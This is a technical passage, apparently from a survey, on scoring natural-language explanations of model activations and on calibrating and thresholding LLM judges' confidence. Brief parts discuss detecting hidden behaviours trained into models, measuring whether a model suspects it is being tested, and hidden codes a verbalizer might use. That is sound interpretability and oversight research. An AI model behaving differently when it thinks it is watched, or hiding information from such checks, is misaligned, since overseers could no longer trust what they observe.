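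A low score can mean that the description is wrong, that the simulator predicts poorly, or that the neuron responds to several unrelated things and has no good short description. A high score may be weak evidence that the description is accurate if the test texts are all ones that activate the neuron most strongly, since the description could be wrong about weaker activations. The method is also slow, because the simulator has to make a prediction for every token.

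*Detection scoring* is cheaper. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues used it in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2025):

1. Mix excerpts that activate the neuron with excerpts that don't.
2. Give a judge the description and the excerpts, and ask which ones should activate the neuron.
3. Score the description by how often the judge is right.

This test doesn't measure how active the neuron is or identify which word activates it. It can also overrate a broad description if the inactive excerpts are chosen at random. "Place names" would score nearly as well as "European capitals", because few random excerpts mention any place. Adding near misses, such as excerpts about cities outside Europe, makes the test stricter. The score also depends on how many of the excerpts are active. Suppose the judge picks 95% of the active excerpts and 2% of the inactive ones.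 With equal numbers of each, the judge is right 96.5% of the time. But if the neuron is active in only 1% of ordinary excerpts, only about a third of those the judge picks would activate it.

Both methods test only what activates a neuron. The explanation that a neuron responds to city names could get a perfect score even if the neuron had no effect on the model's answer. An explanation of the answer that relied on that neuron would then be unfaithful.

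Newer tests therefore include predictions about interventions. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, took an activation from a model processing "Rome is the capital of" and put it into the same model processing "Paris is the capital of". They then trained models to predict whether the answer would change, and to what. After training on its own activations, Qwen3-8B predicted the exact result in 64% of cases, up from 5% before. In a similar test, its score rose from 9% to 83% when predicting how its answer to a multiple-choice question would change if a hint were removed. These explanations are graded against the measured result, so the grades don't depend on what a judge finds plausible.

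### When the reference or the judge is wrong

Li and colleagues also trained models to describe *features*, which are directions in a network's activations that often correspond to a recognisable concept. Each feature already had a label from a public database, and GPT-4.1-mini judged how similar the new description was to the label.

A person then examined 100 descriptions that the judge had given the lowest possible score:

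| Source of the low score | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Wrong, vague or noisy label | 43.5% |
| The explainer's mistake | 27% |
| Feature active too rarely to describe well | 18% |
| The judge's mistake | 11% |

In one case, the feature responded to phrases such as "rather than" and "not". The explainer correctly described them as comparisons or contrasts, but the label in the database was about technical and computational terms. The judge was right that the two didn't match, but the error was in the label. When the judge was wrong, it had usually rejected a description that differed only slightly from the label.

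The simulation scores also suggest that the labels were poor. The labels scored 0.43 on average, and the trained explainer's own descriptions scored slightly higher, at 0.45 or 0.46.

The examination covered only the lowest scores, so it did not measure how often the judge accepted a bad description. In a separate check, a person and the judge compared 100 pairs of descriptions. They gave the same verdict on 64 pairs and opposite verdicts on three. In most of the rest, one of them saw a tie. This level of agreement seems good enough for comparing explainers by their average scores, but a single low score is weak evidence that a description is wrong.

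### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026, Anthropic released a more ambitious method that trains two language models together (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). The first, the verbalizer, describes an activation in a few short paragraphs. The second, the reconstructor, is trained to recover the activation from that description alone. If it succeeds, the description must have contained information about the activation.

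The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing the mean, and 1 means it is perfect. Training starts with summaries of texts that Claude has written, which brings the pair's score to about 0.3 or 0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to good reconstructions, and the final scores are between 0.6 and 0.8.

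The descriptions have led to discoveries. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the user's first language being Russian, which led the researchers to look for, and find, faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers.

But the descriptions also contain many false claims. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text never mentioned. Claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about names or details, and even false claims were usually related to the text.

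Good reconstruction doesn't prove that any single claim in a description is true, because the reward applies to the whole description and doesn't require it to be accurate. If the verbalizer always wrote "cat" for texts about dogs and "dog" for texts about cats, the reconstructor would learn the same swap and reconstruct just as well. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so the information seems to be in the meaning of the words and not in their order or style. The swap would also pass this test, because paraphrasing or translating "cat" preserves its meaning.

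In a follow-up experiment, researchers trained such a system on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, after telling Claude to write false statements about the texts instead of the usual summaries. By the end of training, 99.3% of the verbalizer's statements were "implausible", which here means false about the text. The system's FVE was 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a system trained on ordinary summaries.

The ordinary system wasn't very truthful either. Its share of true statements fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning, even as the reconstruction improved. One likely reason the reconstruction could still improve is that a few correct details carry most of the information. The verbalizer usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and a system trained to describe only the end of each text reached 0.67.

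This was a small, fairly old model with little training data. Anthropic's system for Opus 4.6 was considerably more accurate, with 64% of its claims about theme and 24% of its claims about details correct, although its reconstruction score (FVE) was lower, at 0.61. Because this comparison is across different models, it can't explain the gap, but it shows that a better reconstruction score needn't come with more accurate descriptions.

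### Scoring each claim separately

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) proposes scoring one claim at a time. A researcher reverses a single claim, keeps the rest of the description the same, and measures how much worse the reconstruction gets. With z for the description, z′ for the edited version, h for the activation and R for the reconstructor, the claim's *grounding* is

cos(R(z), h) − cos(R(z′), h)

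where the cosine measures how closely two activations point in the same direction. If changing "the text mentions a king" to "the text doesn't mention a king" lowers it from 0.85 to 0.70, the claim's grounding is 0.15. The edit has to be very precise, because changing anything else as well can make a claim look several times more grounded than it is.

The paper treats being grounded and being true as separate properties. The claim about the king might be false but still grounded if the verbalizer mentions a king whenever a text is about a dynasty and the reconstructor has learned this pattern. A claim can also be true but ungrounded, such as a correct guess that the reconstructor does not use. Even a claim that is both true and grounded might not describe anything the model used to produce its answer.

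Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried a similar test by deleting claims. On average, deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the results for single claims were so noisy that they call the reconstructor only a weak check. True claims were also more likely than false ones to appear in the descriptions of several nearby tokens, so repetition is another clue that a claim is true.

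It would be better to train verbalizers to make fewer false claims in the first place. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) found that ordinary training makes the descriptions more useful for predicting behaviour but also adds more unsupported details. But in Anthropic's tests on Claude models, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat, so the problem may depend on the model or how it is trained.

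Chen suggests that part of the problem is rewarding a single best guess. Two descriptions can lead to the same guess, with the same average error, while fitting different sets of activations. Chen's alternative, Flow-NLA, models the whole range of activations that fit a description. In tests on three families of open models, it kept the gains in usefulness and slowed the growth of false details.

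Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, also reduced the number of false claims and used information from several layers and positions in the network. They tested the descriptions on practical questions, such as whether a hint had misled a model or whether the model had made something up without saying so. All their measures improved early in training, but some of these auditing results got worse with further training.

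### Checking a description against behaviour

A description of an activation might be true without explaining what the model did. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) contrasts reconstruction with the field's older standard of proof, which is to change something inside the network and see whether the output changes as the explanation predicts.

In a few cases, Anthropic's researchers tested a description by editing it and checking whether the model's behavior changed. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme, the description of its activation suggested that it planned to end with "rabbit". The researchers changed the references to a rabbit into references to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then switched its rhyme about half the time. This is good evidence that the general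 plan was real, but the edit changed many claims at once, so it can't show which of them mattered.

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether such descriptions help a model predict the effects of edited prompts. They also tried two other tools: activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations, and sparse autoencoders, which split an activation into labelled features. These are the AUROCs for Gemma-3-27B:

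| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

None of the tools helped, and two made Gemini clearly worse. The descriptions usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but stated that the cause led to the behaviour for only 3 of the 479 edits that mattered (0.6%).

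The descriptions were sometimes misleading. In one case, Gemma had to look up what goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, and it filled in the channel name "xqc". It had copied the name from a default value in an unrelated tool, and replacing that value stopped the behaviour. But the descriptions mentioned famous streamers, which suggested that Gemma had recalled one. The predictor slightly favoured the right answer before it was given the descriptions, and they led it to the wrong one.

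The same kinds of tools do help investigators find hidden behaviours that researchers deliberately trained into a model. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such training leaves unusual content in the activations, whereas the cause of an ordinary behaviour is usually in the prompt. They also barred the predictors in their test from intervening on the model, because that would come close to running the experiment whose result they were supposed to predict.

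The hardest claims to check are about thoughts a model never expresses, such as a suspicion that it is being tested. Editing a prompt can't directly reveal whether the model had that suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead checked whether the descriptions mentioned testing more often when a model had more reason to suspect it. The descriptions mentioned it more often for test transcripts than for real use, and less often after the researchers made the tests more realistic. A language model decided which descriptions counted as mentioning testing, and it agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of a sample. That agreement shows only that the judge read the descriptions correctly. The pattern across many transcripts supports using the method to compare groups of them, but it can't confirm that the model suspected a test in any particular transcript.

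## Where a judge's confidence score comes from

A judge that is right 90% of the time gives no hint about which verdicts are wrong. A confidence score should provide that hint, so that a person can check the doubtful verdicts and leave the rest. Developers have four main ways to get one. They can ask the judge for a percentage, read off the probability that the model gave to the word "flawed" or "sound", run the judge several times and count how often its verdicts agree, or check whether its written reasoning supports its verdict. (Agreement between *different* models comes up in "Models judging themselves and models like them".)

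A confidence score applies to the judge's verdict rather than to the explanation being judged. If the only possible verdicts are "sound" and "flawed", a verdict of "sound" at 90% confidence amounts to a 10% chance that the explanation is flawed. AUROC here measures how well the scores rank right verdicts above wrong ones.

### Calibration and ranking

Suppose two judges each give 100 verdicts and get 90 right. Judge A's stated confidence is 90% every time, while Judge B's is 60% when it is right and 50% when it is wrong.

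Judge A is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are all the same, so they don't help anyone choose which verdicts to check. Judge B's percentages are much too low for its right verdicts and much too high for its wrong ones. But every right verdict still scores higher than every wrong one, so someone who rechecks the ten verdicts at 50% will find all ten errors.

The usual measure of calibration is *expected calibration error* (ECE). To compute it, sort the verdicts into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the bin's share of the verdicts:

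ECE = Σ (nₖ/N) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

Judge A's ECE is 0. Judge B's is 0.9 × |1 − 0.6| + 0.1 × |0 − 0.5| = 0.41. The result depends on the bins. If the 50% and 60% scores fell into the same bin, its average confidence would be 59% and its accuracy 90%, so Judge B's ECE would be 0.31.

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Judge A gets 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09, and judge B gets 0.9 × 0.4² + 0.1 × 0.5² = 0.169. Judge A therefore has the better Brier score, even though only judge B's confidence is lower on wrong verdicts than on right ones.

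A formula from weather forecasting shows why:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

*Reliability* is a squared version of the calibration gap, so lower is better despite the name. *Resolution* is how much accuracy differs between verdicts with different scores. *Uncertainty* depends only on the overall accuracy. The three terms are 0, 0 and 0.09 for judge A, and 0.169, 0.09 and 0.09 for judge B. No judge with 90% accuracy can have a higher resolution than judge B.

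### Asking for a percentage

The easiest score to get is a number that the judge writes next to its verdict. This takes a few extra words in the same call and works with any model. But the number is also generated text, and models tend to write high, round numbers regardless of what they are judging, so researchers have usually preferred token probabilities.

*Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) tested whether that preference still makes sense for judges built on newer commercial models. Ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google checked 2,700 claims against source texts, answering "true" or "false" with a confidence from 0 to 100. The basic prompt defined each range of confidence scores. The full prompt also warned the judge that it had "been consistently overconfident in past evaluations" and told it to argue for "true" and then for "false" before deciding.

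The table gives results for five of the ten judges. The calibration error is a version of ECE in which every bin holds the same number of cases.

| Judge | Calibration error, basic prompt | Calibration error, full prompt | Change in balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.2% | 4.4% | −2.4 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.7% | 13.5% | −2.7 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.7% | 9.1% | +0.6 points |
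| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.1% | 3.3% | +1.1 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.1% | 11.2% | −0.3 points |

The full prompt lowered the calibration error of all ten judges. Hsiao's main finding is that the five newer models kept their accuracy with this prompt, gaining 0.7 points on average, while the five older ones lost 1.8. (Hsiao calls the older group "pre-2025", but it includes GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both released in 2025.) The older models ended up better calibrated, though. Their average calibration error fell from 11.3% to 6.7%, while that of the newer ones fell from 11.0% to 7.9%.

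Nearly all of the improvement came from the warning, which on its own cut the error by 3.6 points in the newer models. The debate alone made almost no difference. The warning presumably works because these judges were overconfident, so it could easily do harm with a judge that is too cautious.

The prompt also included a warning that the judge was especially overconfident when answering "false". This warning seems risky for screening explanations, because the judge catches flaws by answering "false". Balanced accuracy could stay the same while the miss rate rises, if the false alarm rate falls by the same amount.

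### The probability of the verdict token

At each step, a language model computes a probability for every token it could write next. If a judge's allowed verdicts are "flawed" and "sound", it might give "flawed" a probability of 0.30 and "sound" 0.10, with the rest spread over words such as "The". The raw score for "flawed" is then 0.30. Many developers count only the allowed verdicts, which gives 0.30/(0.30 + 0.10) = 0.75.

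The choice can change the ECE a lot. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, computed it both ways for 125 combinations of model, task and prompt, using small open models that were answering questions rather than judging. The two results differed by 0.149 on average. In one case, the ECE was 0.891 with the raw probability and 0.066 with the other formula. Part of the difference came from an inconsistency in how their program identified the model's answer. Without it, the average difference was 0.114.

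A method called G-Eval averages the judge's possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. If "4" has a probability of 0.6 and "5" has 0.4, the score is 4.4. This allows much finer distinctions than the rating alone.

Token probabilities take almost no extra work to get if the provider returns them, but they can be close to 1 for nearly every verdict. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) had GPT-4.1-mini check summaries, general facts and scientific claims against evidence and reply in a structured format. On all three datasets, over 99% of the verdict tokens had a probability above 0.999. The probabilities ranked verdicts about as well as guessing for general facts (AUROC 0.52) and scientific claims (0.51), and worse than guessing for summaries (0.37).

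A likely reason is that the judge writes its analysis before its verdict. The analysis then determines the verdict word, just as firmly when it is mistaken as when it is correct. But Qi and colleagues also tested the method on questions from their own company, the job site Indeed, and token probabilities reached an AUROC of 0.91 on one of them. So it seems worth testing token probabilities on the actual task before rejecting them.

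Hsiao compared stated confidence with G-Eval on news summaries, using GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. With each GPT generation, the ranking by stated confidence came closer to the experts' ranking, while G-Eval's results went up and down. On the two GPT-5 models, stated confidence also depended less than G-Eval on how subjective the question was. The comparison covers only four models, and the two methods used different prompts, one for a rating (G-Eval) and the other for "true" or "false". It also measures agreement with experts' ratings, which is not quite the same as detecting when a verdict is wrong.

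### Which models still return token probabilities

Whether token probabilities work no longer matters for many of the leading commercial models, because users can't get them. Claude models have never returned them. Anthropic's documentation page *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, lists the request for them as ignored and the field in the reply as always empty.

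OpenAI still returns them from some models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* requires developers to leave out the request unless they turn reasoning off. They can do that with GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not with GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. The guide doesn't cover GPT-6.2 Astra.

Google stopped returning token probabilities from its newer Gemini models within about a year of announcing them. Dong (2025) announced the feature in July 2025 in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*. J_Kvt later asked on Google's developer forum why it had disappeared, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*. The reply was that the 3.X models no longer return token probabilities and that this is intended. The exchange doesn't mention Gemini 4.

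So the clearest remaining option among these providers is an OpenAI model with reasoning off, which is a poor choice for a judge that has to work through a proof or a set of rules. Even with reasoning off, support for token probabilities may be patchy. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer reports that the list of probabilities came back empty when structured output was on, and many judges use that format. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users describe errors when they requested the probabilities of alternative tokens as well as the chosen one. Without the alternatives, you can't calculate the 0.75 in the example above.

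Anyone who runs an open model on their own machines can read all the probabilities directly.

### Running the judge several times

A developer can also run the same prompt several times, with some randomness, and use the share of runs that return the most common verdict as the confidence score. If 8 of 10 runs return "flawed", the score is 0.8. Ten runs take ten times as much compute as one, and the score is still rough. If the judge would return "flawed" 80% of the time in the long run, the share in ten runs will typically be off by about 13 percentage points.

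The bigger problem is that a judge can be consistently wrong. It might accept the loan letter's claim about the postcode in all ten runs, without any evidence, because the claim sounds reasonable.

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compares sampling with stated confidence and with a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's activations. The researchers tested five small open models from the Qwen2.5 family on factual and mathematical questions. The table covers the 842 questions for which all three scores were available, 28% of which the models answered correctly. The researchers had already recalibrated the scores for each model and task.

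| Source of the score | ECE | Resolution | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence had the best ECE and the worst Brier score. After recalibration, its scores mostly stayed close to the average accuracy, rather like judge A's. A model that always output the average accuracy, 28%, would have a perfect ECE of 0 but a Brier score of 0.202. Sampling was less well calibrated than stated confidence but had twice the resolution, so its Brier score was better.

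Sampling looked less effective with a judge. In Qi and colleagues' tests, agreement among five samples from GPT-4.1-mini gave an AUROC of 0.65 on 500 summaries and 0.58 on 500 factual claims. The two studies used different models, tasks and measures, so their results don't contradict each other, but they make it hard to recommend sampling for judges without testing it first.

### Checking whether the reasoning supports the verdict

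If a judge writes "this claim is supported" after every claim and then concludes "flawed", something has gone wrong. Qi and colleagues' method, VERDI, looks for mismatches like this. The judge first lists the claims in a text, checks each against the evidence, and then gives a verdict. A program computes the share of steps that agree with the verdict:

step–verdict alignment = steps that support the verdict / steps that reach a conclusion

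In the paper's example, a judge checks three claims about a job applicant. The résumé supports the claims about Python experience and a cloud computing certificate, but it doesn't mention the third claim, that the applicant led a team of 12. The judge was told to answer "no" if any claim lacked support, so "no" is the right verdict. The paper gives the alignment as 2/3, but by the paper's own definition it should be 1/3, because only the step about the team supports "no".

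This is a problem when judging explanations, because one false claim is enough to make a text flawed. If a judge correctly flags a text because one of its 20 claims is false, the alignment is only 1/20. If the judge overlooked the false claim and called the same text sound, the alignment would be 1.

Besides alignment, VERDI measures how lopsided the results for the separate claims are, checks whether the judge's quotations appear in the source, and records simple features of the reasoning, such as its length and the number of words like "however" and "not". A regression fitted to labelled verdicts combines all of these into one score. This needs no extra calls to the judge, but it needs a few hundred labels.

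On the three public datasets, VERDI's AUROCs with GPT-4.1-mini were 0.72 for summaries, 0.74 for general facts and 0.91 for scientific claims. On the same 500 summaries that Qi and colleagues used for sampling, VERDI scored 0.67, barely above sampling's 0.65. On the factual claims, VERDI scored 0.74, well above sampling's 0.58.

Qi and colleagues also compared VERDI with stated confidence and token probabilities on texts about job applicants. These are the AUROCs for GPT-4.1-mini, with about 476 texts per question:

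| Question for the judge | Token probability | Stated confidence | VERDI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does the text attribute any facts to the applicant? | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Are those facts accurate? | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Are the skills mentioned relevant? | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| Does the text promise too much? | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.46 |

VERDI did best on accuracy and relevance, and it was worse than guessing on exaggerated promises, where there is little evidence to check step by step. The AUROCs in the top row mean very little because the judge got 98.7% of those verdicts right, so they are based on only about six errors.

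In a comparison on four datasets, alignment, the idea behind the method, had AUROCs of only 0.53 to 0.70 on its own. Length, word counts and the number of quotations together had AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.84, about as good as the full set of features on most of the datasets. How well these simple features work probably depends on how a given judge writes about a given kind of text. When Qi and colleagues fitted VERDI to their company's data and applied it to the public summaries, its AUROC was only 0.52. A version fitted to the general facts did better, with an AUROC of 0.76 on the company's data.

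No version of this method can catch a mistake that runs through the whole argument. Of the judge's errors on general facts, 59% had an alignment of at least 0.8. In these cases the judge had typically misread the evidence and then reasoned consistently from the misreading.

### Why studies disagree about stated confidence

Hsiao recommends stated confidence for judges, while Ghosh and colleagues advise against relying on it alone. Karmakar and Chatterjee report the worst results. They tested five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions with up to ten options. The models got 16% to 29% right, and their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 points above their accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.61 to 0.78 for stated confidence and 0.09 to 0.50 for token probabilities.

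Much of the gap between this and Hsiao's results is probably due to task difficulty. A model that always gives 90% confidence is off by 10 points if it is right 80% of the time, and by 65 points if it is right 25% of the time. Hsiao's judges had a balanced accuracy of about 80%. Karmakar and Chatterjee's small models also did much better on easier tasks, where their stated confidence was sometimes better calibrated than their token probabilities.

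The score also depends on how the request is worded. Ghosh and colleagues asked the same models for their confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a choice to answer or pass. In the third format, a right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two, and a pass scored zero. The numbers had a correlation of only 0.13 with the labels and −0.07 with the choice to answer.

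Under those scoring rules, a model should pass on a question only if its chance of being right is below two-thirds. But the models gave a confidence of 90 or more in 87% of cases, and then passed on 27% of those questions. This makes it hard to see the confidence score as a stable property of the model.

Sometimes a program can't read a confidence score from the model's reply. On one task, Karmakar and Chatterjee's program could read a score from only 0.2% of Mistral-7B's replies to one prompt, but from at least 94% of its replies to three other prompts. An average over all the prompts would hide this failure.

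Differences between the models tested may explain part of the disagreement, but how much is unclear. Hsiao's calibration results cover only large commercial models, while the two question-answering studies tested only small open ones. Ghosh and colleagues' low ECE of 0.037 was measured after recalibration, so it can't be compared with Karmakar and Chatterjee's figures or taken as support for stated confidence in small models.

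These results suggest trusting a judge's stated percentages more on material it usually gets right. Checking a loan letter against the application form is close to Hsiao's task. When the judge is checking a long proof or an account of what happened inside a neural network, a stated 90% could be as far off as the small models' stated confidence was on MMLU-Pro. None of these four studies tested a strong model as a judge on material where most of its verdicts were wrong.

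### Platt scaling

Developers who have labelled verdicts can correct the scale of a score. *Platt scaling* does this by passing the raw score s through an S-shaped curve:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(as + b))

A program chooses a and b so that the resulting probabilities fit the labelled verdicts as well as possible. Suppose that verdicts with a stated confidence of 95% are right 80% of the time, and those with 75% are right 60% of the time. The curve through both points has a = 4.9 and b = −3.3, and it turns a stated 85% into about 71%.

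Scaling can repair judge B almost completely. The curve would move 60% close to 100% and 50% close to 0%, and both the ECE and the Brier score would fall to nearly zero. Scaling can't help judge A, because its scores are all identical to each other beforehand and will still be identical to each other afterwards.

Rescaling scores with a rising curve keeps them in the same order, so AUROC doesn't change. If a judge gives its wrong verdicts the same range of scores as its right ones, Platt scaling will produce calibrated probabilities that are all close to the judge's average accuracy.

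The exception is when wrong verdicts tend to have higher scores than right ones, which makes the fitted a negative and reverses the order. Qi and colleagues' token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.37, so their order still carried some information, and reversing it would give 0.63. Qi and colleagues nevertheless argue that Platt scaling couldn't fix these probabilities, because nearly all of them were above 0.999. For Qwen3.5-27B on the same summaries, reversing the token probabilities would raise the AUROC from 0.33 to 0.67, slightly above VERDI's 0.64. VERDI also used labels, so comparing it with the reversed probabilities would have been fairer, though a backwards score can't be relied on to stay backwards on new texts.

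Recalibration can also make the ranking look better than it is when researchers pool several tasks. If they fit a separate curve for each task, all scores rise on an easy task and fall on a hard one. The pooled scores then separate right answers from wrong ones partly because they separate easy tasks from hard ones. In Ghosh and colleagues' data, stated confidence and the probe's scores had a pooled correlation of 0.09 before recalibration and 0.83 afterwards, mostly for this reason. That increase would not help someone screening explanations of a single kind.

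The fitted curve becomes less reliable as the new verdicts differ more from the labelled ones. If a judge was right 80% of the time on the labelled texts but is right 60% of the time on a new explainer's texts, its corrected scores could be about 20 points too high on average. Guarantees based on confidence scores have a similar limitation, as "Setting and comparing confidence thresholds" explains.

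## Setting and comparing confidence thresholds

A confidence score is useful only with a rule for acting on it, usually a threshold. The system accepts the judge's verdict if the score is above the threshold. If the score is below it, the judge abstains and the system escalates the explanation to a person or a stronger judge.

### A threshold set by cost

Suppose a judge calls a loan letter sound and has a calibrated probability p of being right. If an unnoticed flaw costs the lender C and a review by a person costs c, passing the letter costs (1 − p)C on average and escalating it costs c. The two are equal when

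p = 1 − c/C

If a review costs $6 and a missed flaw costs $120, the confidence threshold is 0.95. Passing a letter at 0.97 confidence costs $3.60 on average, so the lender should pass it. Passing one at 0.90 costs $12 on average, so a review is cheaper.

Verdicts of "flawed" need their own threshold because a false alarm costs a different amount from a missed flaw. If the lender rewrites every flagged letter at $20 each, a false alarm wastes $20, and the threshold for acting without a $6 review is 1 − 6/20 = 0.70.

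The formula assumes that the reviewer catches every flaw. If the reviewer misses 20% of them, escalation is less valuable, and the threshold for passing a letter falls to 1 − 6/(0.8 × 120), or about 0.94.

This method doesn't work if the judge's confidence scores are too high. In the Platt scaling example, verdicts with a stated confidence of 95% were right 80% of the time. Passing those letters would cost $24 each, four times the price of a review. The fitted curve corrects even a stated confidence of 100% to about 84%, so a person should review every letter that this judge calls sound.

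In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) tested treating a model's confidence score as the probability that its verdict is correct. GPT-4 chose the better of two texts, and they accepted its verdict if its confidence was at least as high as the accuracy they wanted. The accepted verdicts met a target of 90% agreement with people on summaries in 42% of 1,000 random trials, and a target of 85% on Chatbot Arena in 0.1% of trials.

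Sometimes no threshold would help much, because the model is almost as confident when it is wrong as when it is right. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), models compared search results for relevance. On one dataset, Gemma's average confidence was 0.979 when it was right and 0.964 when it was wrong.

### Thresholds set on labelled cases

Developers can avoid relying on the scale of the score by using only the order it gives and counting errors. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, do this for judges of short factual answers:

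1. Run the judge on answers with known labels, and sort its verdicts from most to least certain.
2. For each possible cut-off, count the accepted verdicts and the errors among them.
3. Compute an upper bound on the true error rate at that cut-off.
4. Choose the loosest cut-off whose bound is below the target.

The third step uses the Clopper–Pearson bound. If w of m accepted verdicts are wrong, the bound is the error rate R that solves

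P(at most w errors in m verdicts, given R) = 0.05

If the true rate were any higher than R, a result this good would have less than a 5% chance of occurring.

If none of the accepted verdicts is wrong, the bound on the error rate is the same as for a judge that catches every planted flaw. Showing with 95% statistical confidence that the error rate is below 5% takes 59 accepted verdicts without an error, since 0.95⁵⁸ is 0.051 and 0.95⁵⁹ is 0.0485. With one error it takes 93 verdicts, and with two it takes 124. With 1,000 accepted verdicts, the judge can make up to 38 errors and still meet the same standard.

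Here is a made-up example with a target of 10%:

| Accepted verdicts | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 3 | 3.0% | 7.6% |
| 200 | 10 | 5.0% | 8.3% |
| 300 | 24 | 8.0% | 11.1% |

Of these three cut-offs, the developer should choose the one that accepts 200. The one that accepts 300 has an observed error rate below 10%, but its true rate could easily be above that. Jung and colleagues also tried choosing cut-offs by the observed rate alone. With GPT-4 as the judge, this met the target in only 48% of trials on summaries and 54% on Chatbot Arena, roughly what one would expect if the observed rate is about as likely to be too low as too high.

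When the judge is screening explanations, the target error rate has to be well below the proportion of explanations that are flawed, or a judge that passes everything could meet it. It also seems better to set the confidence threshold for "sound" verdicts separately, based on how many of the explanations judged sound are actually flawed. Otherwise, high accuracy on flagged explanations can hide low accuracy on passed ones.

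### The price of trying many cut-offs

For a single cut-off chosen in advance, the bound has at most a 5% chance of being too low. Trying many cut-offs and keeping the loosest one that passes increases the risk of choosing one that passed only by chance. With 20 independent tries, the chance that at least one bound is too low could reach 64%. In practice, the tries overlap heavily because a loose cut-off accepts everything that a strict one does, so the risk is smaller but can still be well above 5%.

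The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of cut-offs. With 100 cut-offs, each gets 0.05%, and the judge needs at least 149 accepted verdicts without an error instead of 59. Badshah and colleagues search over pairs of cut-offs, because their judge can give a second verdict after a web search. With up to 1,000 values for each cut-off, there can be up to a million pairs, which raises the minimum to as many as 328.

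Badshah and colleagues leave this correction out of their main results. At a 20% error target, it reduced coverage from 74% to 30% on one set of questions and from 82% to 5% on another, but barely changed it on the two easier sets. They argue that the correction is much too strict because neighbouring cut-offs accept almost the same verdicts. That seems right, but their proof covers only the corrected version. Without the correction, the average error rate stayed at or below the target in every setting, but this average over 100 random splits doesn't show how often a single calibration exceeded the target.

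Jung and colleagues instead use *fixed-sequence testing*. They test the cut-offs in a set order, from strictest to loosest, and stop at the first one whose bound is above the target. Each test can use the full error allowance, because the procedure can select an unsafe cut-off only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes its test, and the chance of that is no higher than the allowance.

The weakness of this method is that the strictest cut-off may accept so few verdicts that it fails for lack of data. In one run reported in *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), the first cut-off failed and ended the sequence, although later ones would have passed. A developer can reduce this risk by starting at a cut-off that accepts comfortably more than the minimum number of verdicts.

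Saeed and colleagues also trained their confidence score on labelled data, which is another reason a cut-off could look reliable by chance. They therefore split the labelled cases in two, used the first half to fit the score and propose cut-offs, and tested the cut-offs only on the second half.

### Searching the web before abstaining

A judge may be unsure because it lacks a fact it could look up. In the system by Badshah and colleagues, the judge first answers without searching the web. If its uncertainty is above the first cut-off, a program searches the web for the question and adds the top three results to the prompt, and the judge answers again. If its uncertainty is still above the second cut-off, the judge abstains.

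The researchers tested four small open judges on 2,000 questions from each of four sets. The table gives the coverage of one judge, Qwen3-14B, at an error target of 20%.

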